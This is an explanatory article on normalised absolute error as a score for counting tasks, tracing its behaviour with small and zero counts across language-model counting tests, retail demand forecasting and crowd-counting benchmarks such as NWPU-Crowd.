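# Normalised absolute error in tests of counting by language models, and its behaviour when the counts are small

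## Counting tasks and the ways of scoring a wrong count

Normalised absolute error (NAE) is the size of a counting mistake divided by the true count, so a miss by 5 scores 0.5 if there were 10 things to count and 0.05 if there were 100. Forecasters have long used the same ratio, usually written as a percentage. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also used it to score language models on counting tests. Those tests often include small counts, for which NAE behaves in ways a reader might not expect.

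### Three kinds of counting task

A counting task asks a model either to count things or to produce a given number of them. The correct number is the target count, y, and the model's answer is ŷ (read "y-hat").

In a naming task the model receives a list and has to say how many items are in it. Counting the r's in "strawberry" is a different task, because the model has to look inside a single word. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, put lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked seven chat models to return only the number. On lists of common English words the models were right between 30% and 89% of the time. Newer models do better on lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that on lists of up to 20 items, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters were right 78%, 96% and 100% of the time.

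In a production task, the model instead receives the number and has to produce that many things, for example by writing the letter A 40 times. Psychologists give both kinds of task to children, who take several years to master them, and production is the harder kind. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) gave both to language models in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, with production targets from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. Requests for a text of a set length are also production tasks. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts at ten lengths between 16 and 8,192 words.

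The third kind of task uses pictures or video and needs a multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. The correct count depends on how the question is worded. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) note in their survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* that a single traffic scene has different right answers for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars". They also describe a failure that cannot be detected by comparing the model's count with the correct one. Suppose a picture holds ten apples and three red tomatoes, and a model finds seven of the apples, mistakes the three tomatoes for apples, and answers 10. That answer would be marked perfect under every score described below.

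Visual counting is hard for current models. In an experiment in *CountVideoBench* (2026), twenty people and a range of models counted objects in 104 videos, using the same ten frames from each video. The people gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, and the two best models did so 26.9% of the time.

### Right or wrong, and wrong by how much

Those percentages are all exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that equal the target count. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which presents a model for detecting, pointing at and counting objects, states that an error of even one object counts as incorrect. Under that rule, the model scored 89.6% on one set of natural images and 40.4% on a set of scenes that mix several kinds of object.

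Exact-match accuracy is easy to understand and works for any target, including zero, but it ignores the size of the error. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when a list has an odd number of items, some models, including Qwen 2.5 32B, often answer with a nearby even number, such as 12 for a list of 11. Under exact match, 12 scores zero, just as 300 would. All-or-nothing scoring also matters to the debate over whether counting ability appears suddenly as models grow.

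Absolute error keeps the size of the miss. It is |ŷ − y|, the distance between answer and target with the sign dropped. Dropping the sign matters once there is an average to take. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 64-word target and two outputs, one of 0 words and one of 128. With signs kept, the errors of −100% and +100% average to zero, as if the model had followed the instruction perfectly. The mean absolute error (MAE) over n test items is

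MAE = (1/n) × Σ |ŷ − y|

where Σ stands for the sum over all items. Its unit is the thing counted: words, apples, people.

MAE and exact-match accuracy can rank models differently. In the image-counting results of *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, answering directly, gave the exact count 32.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Qwen's answers were further off on average, with an MAE of 6.1 objects compared with Gemini's 3.8.

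The trouble with MAE is that a miss by 10 counts the same whether there were 20 things or 1,000. Large targets tend to bring large misses, and a few of them can settle the average. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Learning to count small and clustered objects with application to bacterial colonies*, where some laboratory plates hold many more colonies than others. Their remedy was to divide each error by its own true count before averaging:

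NAE = |ŷ − y| / y

mean NAE = (1/n) × Σ (|ŷ − y| / y)

Their best model had a mean NAE of 9.64%, or about 0.096, in cross-validation.

The name "NAE" is not settled, so a reader has to check which formula a paper uses. Some authors use it for both the error on a single item and the average over items. *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection* (2026) uses it for the pooled NAE, which is the sum of absolute errors across all scenes divided by the sum of true counts. The pooled NAE equals the MAE divided by the average true count, so on any one test it ranks models in the same order as the MAE, while the mean NAE may rank them differently.

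### Scale invariance and the steps of 1/y

Hou and colleagues describe NAE as scale-invariant, which means that multiplying both the target and the answer by the same positive number doesn't change the score. The number cancels.

|cŷ − cy| / (cy) = |ŷ − y| / y

Normalised absolute error divides the size of the miss by the true count, so answering 11 for 10 and 110 for 100 both score 0.1. Under mean absolute error (MAE), the second miss counts ten times as much as the first. The review *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a ratio of this kind needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Counts meet this requirement, but calling a Celsius forecast "10% too warm" means little because the zero on that scale is arbitrary.

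Scale invariance is a property of the formula and does not determine how a model's errors vary with list length, which can only be learned from data. If a model's errors grew in proportion to the target, its NAE would be the same for short and long lists. If the model were off by one or two at every length, its NAE would fall as the lists got longer, even though its MAE had not improved.

Because counts are whole numbers, NAE for a target y can only be 0, 1/y, 2/y and so on. The smallest possible mistake gives an NAE of 0.01 when y = 100 and 0.5 when y = 2.

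| Target count y | NAE of a miss by one | Scores available below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 only |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | ten, from 0 to 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | one hundred, from 0 to 0.99 |

For a target of 1, NAE does not distinguish a near miss from a bad undercount, because the only possible undercount is 0. Every wrong answer at target y has an NAE of at least 1/y, so the mean NAE at that target is at least the share of wrong answers divided by y. The same mean can therefore describe very different behaviour at different targets. A mean NAE of 0.1 could come from a model that is right four times in five at target 2 and otherwise out by one, or from a model that is out by ten every time at target 100.

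How much a miss by one raises NAE depends on the true counts in the test. Every plate in the colony data holds at least 20 colonies, so a miss by one never gives an NAE above 0.05. The lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used start at three items, where the same miss would give 0.33. When the true count y is 0, NAE is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Tests with empty lists or absent objects therefore need an extra rule, such as the one in *PhysCount* (2026), which raises the denominator to at least 1.

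### Undercounts, overcounts and the answer 0

Because a count cannot go below zero, an undercount can miss the true count y by at most y, so its NAE cannot exceed 1. The NAE of an overcount has no upper limit. With a target of 64 words, an empty output scores 1 and an output of 192 words scores 2. With a target of 16 words, an output of 2,000 words scores 124. Confusing the same two numbers also gives different scores depending on which is correct. Answering 20 when the true count is 10 scores 1, while answering 10 when it is 20 scores 0.5.

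Zhang and colleagues object that the ratio penalises a text three times too long more than an empty one, when both are serious failures. They propose a score between 0 and 100 that falls faster for short outputs than for long ones, because a user can cut surplus words but may have to write missing ones. This reasoning about texts would not carry over to every count. A warehouse whose records show twice its real stock may be worse off than one whose records show half.

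Another way to handle the long tail of NAE is to cap it. *LARFT* (2026), a method for training models to write to a requested length, uses 1 − NAE as the reward and sets negative values to zero. A model asked for 100 words therefore gets zero reward whether it writes nothing, 200 words or 2,000. This prevents one very large error from dominating the average, but it also gives the model no incentive to write 200 words rather than 2,000.

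A program that ignores the input and always answers 0 misses every target by y, so on any test without zero targets it scores 1 on every item and its mean NAE is 1. This is the highest score an undercount can get, which makes it a useful reference point for the uncapped measure. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* makes the same observation about sales and other series, where a flat forecast of zeros can score better than a real one because percentage errors can exceed 100%.

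Language models can do worse than a program that always prints 0, which would have an NAE of 1. Hou and colleagues report a mean NAE of 1.38 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B when the prompt told it to count explicitly, and 1.71 when the prompt gave no advice on counting. A few huge overcounts can lift the mean above 1 even if most answers are close, so we can't tell from the mean alone whether the model was usually far off.

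### How two models can swap places

A hypothetical test has two items, with target counts of 2 and 100. Model A is off by 1 on the first item and correct on the second. Model B is correct on the first item and off by 10 on the second.

| | Answer for target 2 | Answer for target 100 | Exact-match accuracy | MAE | Mean NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 2 | 90 | 50% | 5 | 0.05 |

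Model A is ten times better than model B by MAE but five times worse by mean NAE, and the two have the same exact-match accuracy. Pooled NAE necessarily ranks them in the same order as MAE, at about 0.01 for A and 0.10 for B. All of these results are valid. Someone who needs the grand total should prefer A, which is out by one in 102, while B is better for someone who cares about the proportional error in each separate count.

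Published results contain swaps of the same kind. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models synthetic images of 1 to 100 objects and averaged the absolute error and the NAE over wrong answers only. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a larger average absolute error than InternVL3-1B (32.2 objects against 21.4) but a smaller average NAE (1.95 against 2.24).

Dividing by the target y gives each absolute error a weight of 1/y. Suppose a test uses the targets 10, 20, 30, ..., 100, and a model misses every one by the same amount. Each target then supplies 10% of the total in the MAE. In the mean NAE, target 10 alone supplies about 34%, targets 10 and 20 together supply about 51%, and target 100 supplies about 3%. These shares hold only for misses of equal size. If the misses grew in proportion to the targets, every target would contribute equally to the mean NAE.

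*LIFEBench* reports an extreme case. Suri-I-ORPO, a model built for long texts, had an average NAE of 21.42 at the 16-word target and 0.76 at the 8,192-word target. It missed the short target by about 340 words on average and the long one by about 6,200. But its mean NAE across all ten lengths, 5.06, mostly reflects how it handles requests for a sentence or two. The 16-word target accounted for 42% of that mean, and the 16-word and 32-word targets together accounted for 61%.

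The same weights favour low guesses. On targets from 10 to 100 in tens, a program that always answers 50 has an MAE of 25, the lowest possible for a constant answer, and a mean NAE of 0.82. A program that always answers 20 has a higher MAE, 37, but its mean NAE is 0.61, the lowest possible for a constant answer.

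## Demand forecasting: percentage errors when sales are few or zero

Forecasters call the mean NAE the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For them y is what a shop sold in a given week and ŷ is what it expected to sell. MAPE allows comparisons between products that sell in very different quantities, and many businesses use it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) collects four surveys of businesses and other organisations. In the 1982 survey, 9% of respondents used percentage error, compared with between 44% and 52% in the surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2007.

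MAPE works badly for goods that sell one or two units a week, or none. Spare parts are a common example. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) gives aircraft wings and jet engines as examples of goods for which demand is zero in many periods. Forecasters call this pattern intermittent demand, and they still disagree about how to score forecasts of it.

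### Infinite and undefined scores

If a shop forecasts one sale for a week and makes none, its percentage error is infinite, because the error is divided by actual sales, which are 0. If it forecasts no sales and makes none, the forecast is perfect but the percentage error is 0/0, which is undefined. A single week of either kind makes the average percentage error for the year unusable.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) showed that ordinary data cause this problem. They used four simple methods, including the naive method, which repeats the last observed value, to forecast three series: monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and series N0472 from the M3-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. They then scored the forecasts with measures that other researchers had recommended.

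Many entries in Hyndman and Koehler's tables are infinite, and some are undefined. The lubricant and Disney series both contain exact zeros, which make MAPE infinite or undefined. In the N0472 series, the same value sometimes occurs twice in a row. The naive method's error is then zero, so any measure that divides each error by the naive method's error at the same step fails. Hyndman and Koehler stress that none of the three series is unusual.

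They also found very large scores where the divisor was close to zero. This problem is less severe for counts, because the smallest count above zero is 1, so NAE is never larger than the absolute error. But the scores can still be badly skewed, since only forecasts that are too high can have an error of more than 100%.

### Why percentage error favours low answers

Tofallis points out in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that a firm that uses MAPE to choose between forecasting methods will systematically pick methods whose predictions are too low. In SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011), for example, each roll of a fair die stands for one period's demand. The average roll is 3.5, so 3.5 is the unbiased forecast, and its MAPE is about 71%. Forecasting 2 every time gives about 52%, the lowest MAPE that any constant forecast can reach.

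According to Gneiting's general rule, the best forecast under absolute error is the median of the forecaster's probability distribution, while under absolute percentage error it is the median of the distribution we get by dividing each value's probability by the value itself.

The proof for counts is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the true count is y, with y at least 1. The expected NAE of an answer a is

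E = Σ p(y) × |a − y| / y

Now define new weights q(y) = p(y) / (C × y), where C = Σ p(y) / y. Dividing by C makes the weights add up to 1. The expected NAE becomes

E = C × Σ q(y) × |a − y|

C does not depend on the answer, so expected NAE is lowest when the expected absolute error under the weights q is lowest, which happens at the median of q. Raising the answer slightly reduces the error for every count above it and increases the error by the same amount for every count below it, so raising it helps only while more than half the weight lies above the answer.

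Suppose the true count is 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability. The ordinary median is 2. Dividing each probability by its count gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, or 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the total. More than half the weight is on 1, so the reweighted median is 1.

| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.33 | 1.00 |
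| 1 | 33% | 3.33 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 33% | 5.67 | 4.33 |

Under squared error, the best forecast would be the mean, about 4.33. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) likewise finds three different best forecasts for one series, even though the forecaster knows its true distribution.

The rule also applies when a model assigns some probability to a lower count a and the rest to a higher count b. Answering a gives the lower expected NAE whenever the probability of a is above a / (a + b). For counts of 1 and 2, that threshold is one third. A model that assigns 60% to two objects and 40% to one therefore has an expected NAE of 0.3 if it answers 1 and 0.4 if it answers 2, although 2 is more likely to be right. The threshold rises to 43% for counts of 3 and 4, and to 49.7% for 99 and 100, where NAE barely favours the lower answer.

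This pull towards low answers exists only when the target is uncertain. In a production task the model receives the target, so dividing by y rescales the error on that item without rewarding a low answer. In a naming task, however, a model that tends to undercount when unsure can score better than an equally accurate model that tends to overcount. Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a forecast should either disclose the scoring rule in advance or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or the median.

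His simulation generates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compares three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process and predicts its true mean each day, the "optimist" always predicts 5, and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. Under percentage error, the pessimist beats the statistician by a factor of about 18. A fourth forecaster, who always predicts a number barely above zero, does better than all three, with a mean NAE of 1.00. Because the asset's value can fall very close to zero, this case is more extreme than any possible with counts of at least 1.

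In a more typical example, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) studied retail sales that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed time. They found in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* that, after removing the days without sales, forecasting 1 gives the lowest MAPE for any product that sells up to about 2.21 a day on average. For a product that sells two a day on average, always forecasting 1 gives a MAPE of about 42%, and always forecasting 2 gives about 47%.

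### Dropping the zero periods

Tichy and colleagues had to remove the zeros because MAPE is undefined for them. Prestwich and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kolassa and Schütz, report that many commercial software packages print a MAPE for series with zeros by leaving those periods out without telling the user. They object that the result does not reflect the forecast's true errors.

Suppose a part sells one unit in two weeks out of ten and nothing in the other eight. If the weeks with no sales are excluded, a forecast of 1 every week has a MAPE of 0%, because it is right in both remaining weeks. But it predicts ten sales over the whole period, when there were only two. The problem gets worse as sales get rarer. For a product that sells once in a hundred days on average, always forecasting 1 gives a MAPE of about 0.25% but overstates total sales a hundredfold.

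Some researchers who count objects in images also drop the images with a count of zero. In a test of language models, this would hide every case where a model reports objects when there are none. Leaving zeros out of the average does less harm if researchers disclose it and score those items separately.

### Symmetric and arctangent errors

Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, was meant to correct the harsher treatment of forecasts that are too high. It divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

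sMAPE for one item = 2 × |ŷ − y| / (y + ŷ)

Several incompatible definitions share this name. For this one, R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* gives a maximum of 2, reached when either value is zero, and notes that the ratio is undefined when both are. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, criticises the measure because a true value of zero scores 2 regardless of the forecast. In a counting test, answering 1 when there is nothing to count would therefore score the same as answering 1,000.

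The symmetry is also only partial. With a target of 10, the answers 5 and 20 both score 0.67, so halving and doubling count equally. But 15 scores 0.4, so a miss of 5 is penalised less above the target than below it. An answer of 0 always gets the maximum score when there was something to count, so missing the only object in a picture scores the same as missing all of fifty. The practitioners' journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on sMAPE in 2025. In it, *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposed a version for sparse series, and Kolassa called for more use of simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in different situations.

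Arctangent percentage error is the arctangent of the NAE ratio. The arctangent is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at π/2, about 1.57, for large ones, so small errors keep nearly the same score and huge overcounts cannot dominate the average. According to NumXL's software documentation page *MAAPE Mean Arctangent Absolute Percentage Error*, the score approaches π/2 when the true value is zero and the forecast is not, and is undefined when both are zero.

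| Target | Answer | NAE | sMAPE | Arctangent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 2 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | 2 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a target of zero, both remedies amount to right-or-wrong scoring, and both need an extra rule to give a correct 0 an error of 0. The arctangent does not remove the preference for low answers either. If the count is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10, the best of those three answers is still 1.

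Tofallis proposes the logarithm of the ratio ŷ / y, which avoids that bias. If we take its absolute value, the best answer in the same example is 2, the ordinary median. But the logarithm has no finite value when either the answer or the target is 0.

### Pooled and scaled errors

Another way to deal with zeros is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true values. This is the pooled NAE, which forecasters call the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) or the MAD/mean ratio. It is defined as long as at least one target is above zero. Kolassa and Schütz (2007) explain in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* that it can be read as a mean of percentage errors weighted by the true values. An item with a target of 100 therefore has a hundred times the weight of an item with a target of 1. If a test has ten items with target 1 and one with target 100, a model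 could answer 0 to all ten small items, get the large one right, and still have a pooled NAE of about 0.09.

Kolassa and Schütz listed unbiased method selection as an advantage of the weighted percentage error. But slides from the software company SAP (2016) point out that this measure is only a rescaled MAE, so it favours forecasting the median, which is usually below the mean when sales counts are low. For Poisson sales averaging less than about 0.69 a day, the median is 0. Tichy and colleagues note that the best forecast under this measure is then 0, which gives a pooled error of 100%.

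Prestwich and colleagues tested the problem on simulated demand. In one setting, a sale occurs in 20% of periods and is almost always of a single unit. They compared always forecasting 0 with two standard methods, exponential smoothing and Croston's method. Exponential smoothing averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Croston's method smooths the sizes of the sales and the gaps between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap.

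| Measure (lower is better) | Croston's method | Exponential smoothing | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 |
| MAPE with zero periods dropped | 80.1% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Percentage error against mean demand | 16.0% | 36.9% | 100% |

In the first row, a forecast of 0.2, the correct average, misses by 0.2 in eight periods out of ten and by 0.8 in the other two, for an MAE of 0.32. Always forecasting 0 misses by 1 in two periods out of ten, for an MAE of 0.2. The zero forecast also has the lower pooled error, at 100% compared with 160% for the correct average, although someone managing a store of spare parts would learn nothing from it.

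The last row shows the measure that Prestwich and colleagues propose. It compares each forecast with the average demand of the underlying process and divides the error by that average. In all their simulations it ranks Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and a forecast of zero last. They assumed from the start that this order was correct, which they admit some researchers will dispute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The case against ranking zero first is stronger, because that forecast is useless for deciding how much stock to hold. With real data, a forecaster also has to estimate the true average. A simpler measure divides the ordinary error by the average of the series. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) warns that this can mislead when the average changes over time.

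Hyndman and Koehler's own remedy is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides each error by the average error that the naive method made on past data:

MASE = MAE / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the past data)

where yₜ is the value at time t. If past sales were 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, the changes were 2, 2, 0 and 1, with an average of 1.25. A forecast that misses by 1 then scores 0.8. The denominator is zero only if every past value was the same. Of the measures in Hyndman and Koehler's tables, MASE was the only one they could use on all three series. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds a statistical argument, which is that MASE fits the standard tests of whether two methods are equally accurate and various other measures do not.

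MASE divides MAE by the same number for every method tested on a series, so it shares MAE's weakness on sparse data, and the always-0 forecaster wins under MASE wherever it wins under MAE. Prestwich and colleagues also report that Kolassa and Schütz found it odd that identical forecasts of identical sales get different scores if the two products have different histories.

### Applying the remedies to counting questions

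A test of unrelated counting questions has no past data and no natural order, which rules out MASE in its original form. The naive forecast would be the correct answer to the previous question, so shuffling the questions would change the scores. With targets in the order 1, 2, 50, 51, the average change between consecutive targets is about 16.7, so a miss by 5 scores 0.30. In the order 1, 50, 2, 51, the average change is about 48.7 and the same miss scores 0.10.

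Dividing by a simple baseline's error also works for counting tests if the baseline always gives the same answer. A program that always answers 50 on targets from 10 to 100 has an MAE of 25, so a model with an MAE of 5 would score 0.2. A score above 1 would mean that the model did worse than a program that ignores the question. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* similarly argues that nobody can properly judge a more complex model without a benchmark such as the naive forecast. However, the scaled score ranks models exactly as MAE does, so mistakes on small counts still have little effect when the test also includes large counts.

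Pooled NAE, sMAPE and arctangent error need only the target and the answer, so their formulas work unchanged in counting tests. Of the three, only pooled NAE distinguishes an answer of 1 from an answer of 100 when the target is 0. Its bias towards zero matters less in counting tests than in retail, because a forecaster cannot know next week's sales but a model that counts properly can be right every time. The bias still matters for models that guess, because always answering 0 has the lowest MAE of any constant answer when more than half the targets in a test are 0.

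A test of counting can also divide the error by the expected count, much as forecasters can divide by expected demand, since the test's designer often knows the average count. The error itself should still be the difference between the model's answer and the true count. Comparing a sales forecast with average demand makes sense because the rest is noise that no forecaster could have predicted, but a counting question has a definite right answer, which a model can't find by giving the average instead of counting.

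Tichy and colleagues suggest grouping forecasts of similar size and judging each group against what was achievable at that size, rather than looking for a better formula. They built forecasts for retail data from the M5 forecasting competition that were, by construction, about as good as possible. The pooled error was still 37% for one food department and 77% for a hobby department, because sales of slow-moving goods vary more relative to their average. By MAE, the food forecasts looked worse, at 0.90 units compared with 0.24 for hobbies.

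Forecasters group errors by the forecast, because sales are random and grouping them by outcome introduces hindsight bias. In a counting test, the right answer is fixed before the model sees the question, so researchers can group errors by target instead. Separate scores for targets of 1, 2 and 100 would show which counts a model gets wrong.

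## Crowd counting: how the measure entered the counting of objects

Crowd counting means estimating how many people are in a photograph, usually with a program trained on pictures in which annotators have marked every head. Researchers had a reason to divide errors by the true count, because one photograph may show 80 people and the next 4,000. Under MAE, a 10% error on the larger crowd, or 400 people, counts five times as much as missing all 80 people in the smaller one.

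### Still photographs of dense crowds

*People Counting in High Density Crowds from Still Images* (Bansal and Venkatesh, 2015) is an early example of a paper that reports both MAE and mean NAE. It used 50 photographs with between 96 and 4,633 people in each. A rival method by Lempitsky and colleagues had a lower MAE than Bansal and Venkatesh's own (493 people against 514) but a higher mean NAE (0.61 against 0.54). Bansal and Venkatesh attribute this to the rival method being trained to reduce its largest absolute error. That error usually comes from a very large crowd, so the training favours large crowds and the method does badly on smaller ones.

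They then added 50 photographs of smaller crowds, averaging about 460 people compared with 1,280 in the first set. On all 100 photographs, the MAE of their method fell to 378, while its mean NAE rose to 0.67. They attribute the high NAE to a very small number of photographs with fewer than 500 people. Leaving out the ten worst photographs lowered the mean NAE to 0.41.

A single photograph can also decide a ranking by MAE. In *A Study of Human Gaze Behavior During Visual Crowd Counting* (2020), Annadi, Chen and colleagues gave ten students 30 seconds to estimate the crowd in each of 30 photographs. The student with the lowest MAE, 1,025 people, had a mean NAE of 0.43. Another student had a higher MAE, 1,149, but the lowest mean NAE, 0.34. For the largest crowd, of 12,672 people, the first student answered 9,000 and the second 1,600. Without that photograph, the second student would have had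 the lower MAE, 806 compared with 933.

A third student answered 1,600,000 for the same crowd and had a mean NAE of 9.63, the worst of the ten. Three huge overestimates accounted for about 87% of that figure. The student's median NAE, the middle value of the 30 errors, was 0.63, the sixth best.

### NWPU-Crowd and the rule for empty scenes

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *NWPU-Crowd*, released a much larger benchmark, with 5,109 images and more than 2.1 million marked heads. Each image contains between 0 and 20,033 people. The answers for the 1,500 test images are secret, so researchers submit their counts to a website that scores them. The leaderboard ranks systems by MAE, and also lists mean NAE and a separate MAE for each of five classes of image: those with no people, 1 to 100, 101 to 500, 501 to 5,000, and more than 5,000.

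The 351 images without people are deliberately difficult. They include herds of animals, cartoon crowds, empty halls and sculptures such as the Terracotta Warriors. Many crowd counters estimate the density of people at every point of the image and add up the densities, so a texture that resembles a mass of heads can produce a large count. Wang and colleagues found that almost all the systems they tested did poorly on these scenes.

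NAE is undefined for an empty image, so Wang and colleagues leave such images out of it, though they include them in MAE. Reporting hundreds of people in an empty hall therefore does not raise a system's NAE. The clearest case is DM-Count, in a later version of the leaderboard that Han, Bai and colleagues (2023) published in *STEERER* alongside their own system. DM-Count reported an average of 147 people in scenes with nobody in them. Its mean NAE was 0.169, the lowest of any system listed apart from the two versions of STEERER, and it would have been the same if DM-Count had answered 0 for every empty scene.

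Excluding empty scenes from the NAE is still easy to defend. If the formula divided by 1 whenever the true count was 0, DM-Count's empty scenes would average 147 each and dominate the mean. Publishing the error on empty scenes separately, as the leaderboard does, keeps it visible without distorting the mean. But anyone who quotes only the leaderboard's NAE omits that error.

### Systems that change places on the leaderboard

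The NWPU-Crowd results contain several pairs of systems that MAE and NAE rank in opposite orders. The first two pairs below come from Wang and colleagues and the third from Han and colleagues. In each pair, the first system has the better MAE and the second has the better NAE. The last three columns each give the MAE within one class.

| System | MAE | Mean NAE | No people | 1 to 100 people | Over 5,000 people |
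|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 121.3 | 0.604 | 176.0 | 35.8 | 2,056 |
| C3F-VGG | 127.0 | 0.411 | 140.9 | 26.5 | 2,802 |
| CANNet | 106.3 | 0.295 | 82.6 | 14.7 | 2,647 |
| PCC-Net-VGG | 112.3 | 0.251 | 103.9 | 13.7 | 3,469 |
| P2PNet | 72.6 | 0.192 | 34.7 | 11.3 | 2,312 |
| DM-Count | 88.4 | 0.169 | 146.7 | 7.6 | 2,076 |

The system with the lower NAE always has the smaller error on scenes of 1 to 100 people. CSRNet and CANNet make up for their larger errors there by doing better on the densest scenes. P2PNet does worse than DM-Count on the densest scenes too, but much better on empty ones. If empty scenes make up about 7% of the test images, as they do of the whole dataset, they account for about half of the gap in MAE between the two systems. Among the leading systems that Wang and colleagues tested, PCC-Net-VGG changes rank the most, from fifth of eleven by MAE to second by NAE,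 even though it predicts an average of 104 people in empty scenes.

NWPU-Crowd images hold 418 people on average, so a program that always answers 0 would have an MAE of about 418 and its usual mean NAE of 1. The older network MCNN has a much lower MAE, 233, but a slightly higher mean NAE, 1.06.

Wang and colleagues also tested systems that have to locate each head. On the 500 validation images, the detector Faster R-CNN found only 3.8% of the heads and had the worst MAE of four systems, 377. Yet its mean NAE of 0.80 was better than the 0.93 of VGG+GPR, the system with the best MAE (106). Faster R-CNN does well when heads are large and few. It misses nearly everyone in a dense crowd, but the NAE for an undercounted image can't exceed 1.

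### Two formulas under one name

Each NAE figure above is an average of the ratios for individual images. *Counting Stacked Objects* (Dumery, Etté and colleagues, 2024) uses the name NAE for the pooled version, which divides the total error by the total count.

Mean NAE and pooled NAE can differ greatly. Suppose the true counts are 2 and 1,000 and a system answers 4 and 1,000. The separate normalised errors are 1 and 0, so the mean NAE is 0.5. The pooled NAE is 2 / 1,002, or about 0.002.

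Dumery and colleagues estimate how many identical objects, such as bricks or pieces of pasta, are in a heap or box where most of them are hidden. Their counts range from 19 to 20,063. They say MAE gives too much importance to scenes with high counts, so they report normalised measures to reduce this effect. Pooled NAE can't reduce it, because it is only a rescaled MAE.

Dumery and colleagues also report the symmetric percentage error, sMAPE, which, unlike NAE, they average scene by scene. The choice of measure changes one of their comparisons. They asked 33 people to guess the counts in 45 real scenes and averaged the guesses for each scene. A version of their system that works from colour images had a lower pooled NAE than these averaged guesses (0.57 against 0.60) but a higher sMAPE (74% against 58%). They write that this version still outperforms humans, but against the averaged guesses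 that is true only on the measures in which large scenes dominate. Their full system, which works from estimated depth, beats the averaged guesses on both NAE and sMAPE.

The bacterial-colony study by Zheng and colleagues also normalises because large counts may dominate MAE, but it averages the separate ratios. On 25 test plates, normalising this way reversed the order of two systems. SAFECount had a lower MAE than ACFamNet (10.9 colonies against 11.5) but a higher mean NAE (13.7% against 12.5%). The study's best model, ACFamNet Pro, led on both measures.

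Averaging the ratios can let plates with lower counts dominate instead, even when none of the counts is tiny. Zheng and colleagues also tried ACFamNet on four plates with species unlike those in its training data:

| Plate | True count | Answer | Absolute error | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 306 | 78 | 0.34 |
| B | 124 | 476 | 352 | 2.84 |
| C | 529 | 3 | 526 | 0.99 |
| D | 302 | 832 | 530 | 1.76 |

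The mean NAE is 1.48, and plate B, which has the fewest colonies, accounts for nearly half of it. The network missed almost every colony on plate C, which is one of the two worst results by absolute error, but that miss adds about a third as much to the mean NAE as the overcount on plate B.

### A multimodal crowd counter

Crowd counting has since become a test for multimodal models. In *CrowdCue*, Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs from four crowd datasets, including NWPU-Crowd, and tested it on 1,332 others. They report MAE and a related measure that gives large misses even more weight by squaring the errors, but not NAE.

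The model's MAE was 81.6 people. Farazi and colleagues break this down by crowd size, so each group's share of the total error can be calculated. The 125 images with more than 1,000 people make up 9% of the test but account for about 52% of the error, while the 171 images with up to 50 people make up 13% of the test and account for about 1.4%.

This matters for judging their main idea, which is to run P2PNet on each photograph and give its count to the multimodal model. Overall MAE fell to 72.0 when the count was written into the prompt, and to 62.7 when it was supplied as a picture of printed digits. But in images with up to 50 people, the written count raised the average error from 9.0 to 16.8. The improvement on large crowds outweighed this increase in the overall MAE. Farazi and colleagues recommend the version without the extra count for places where crowds are usually sparse.

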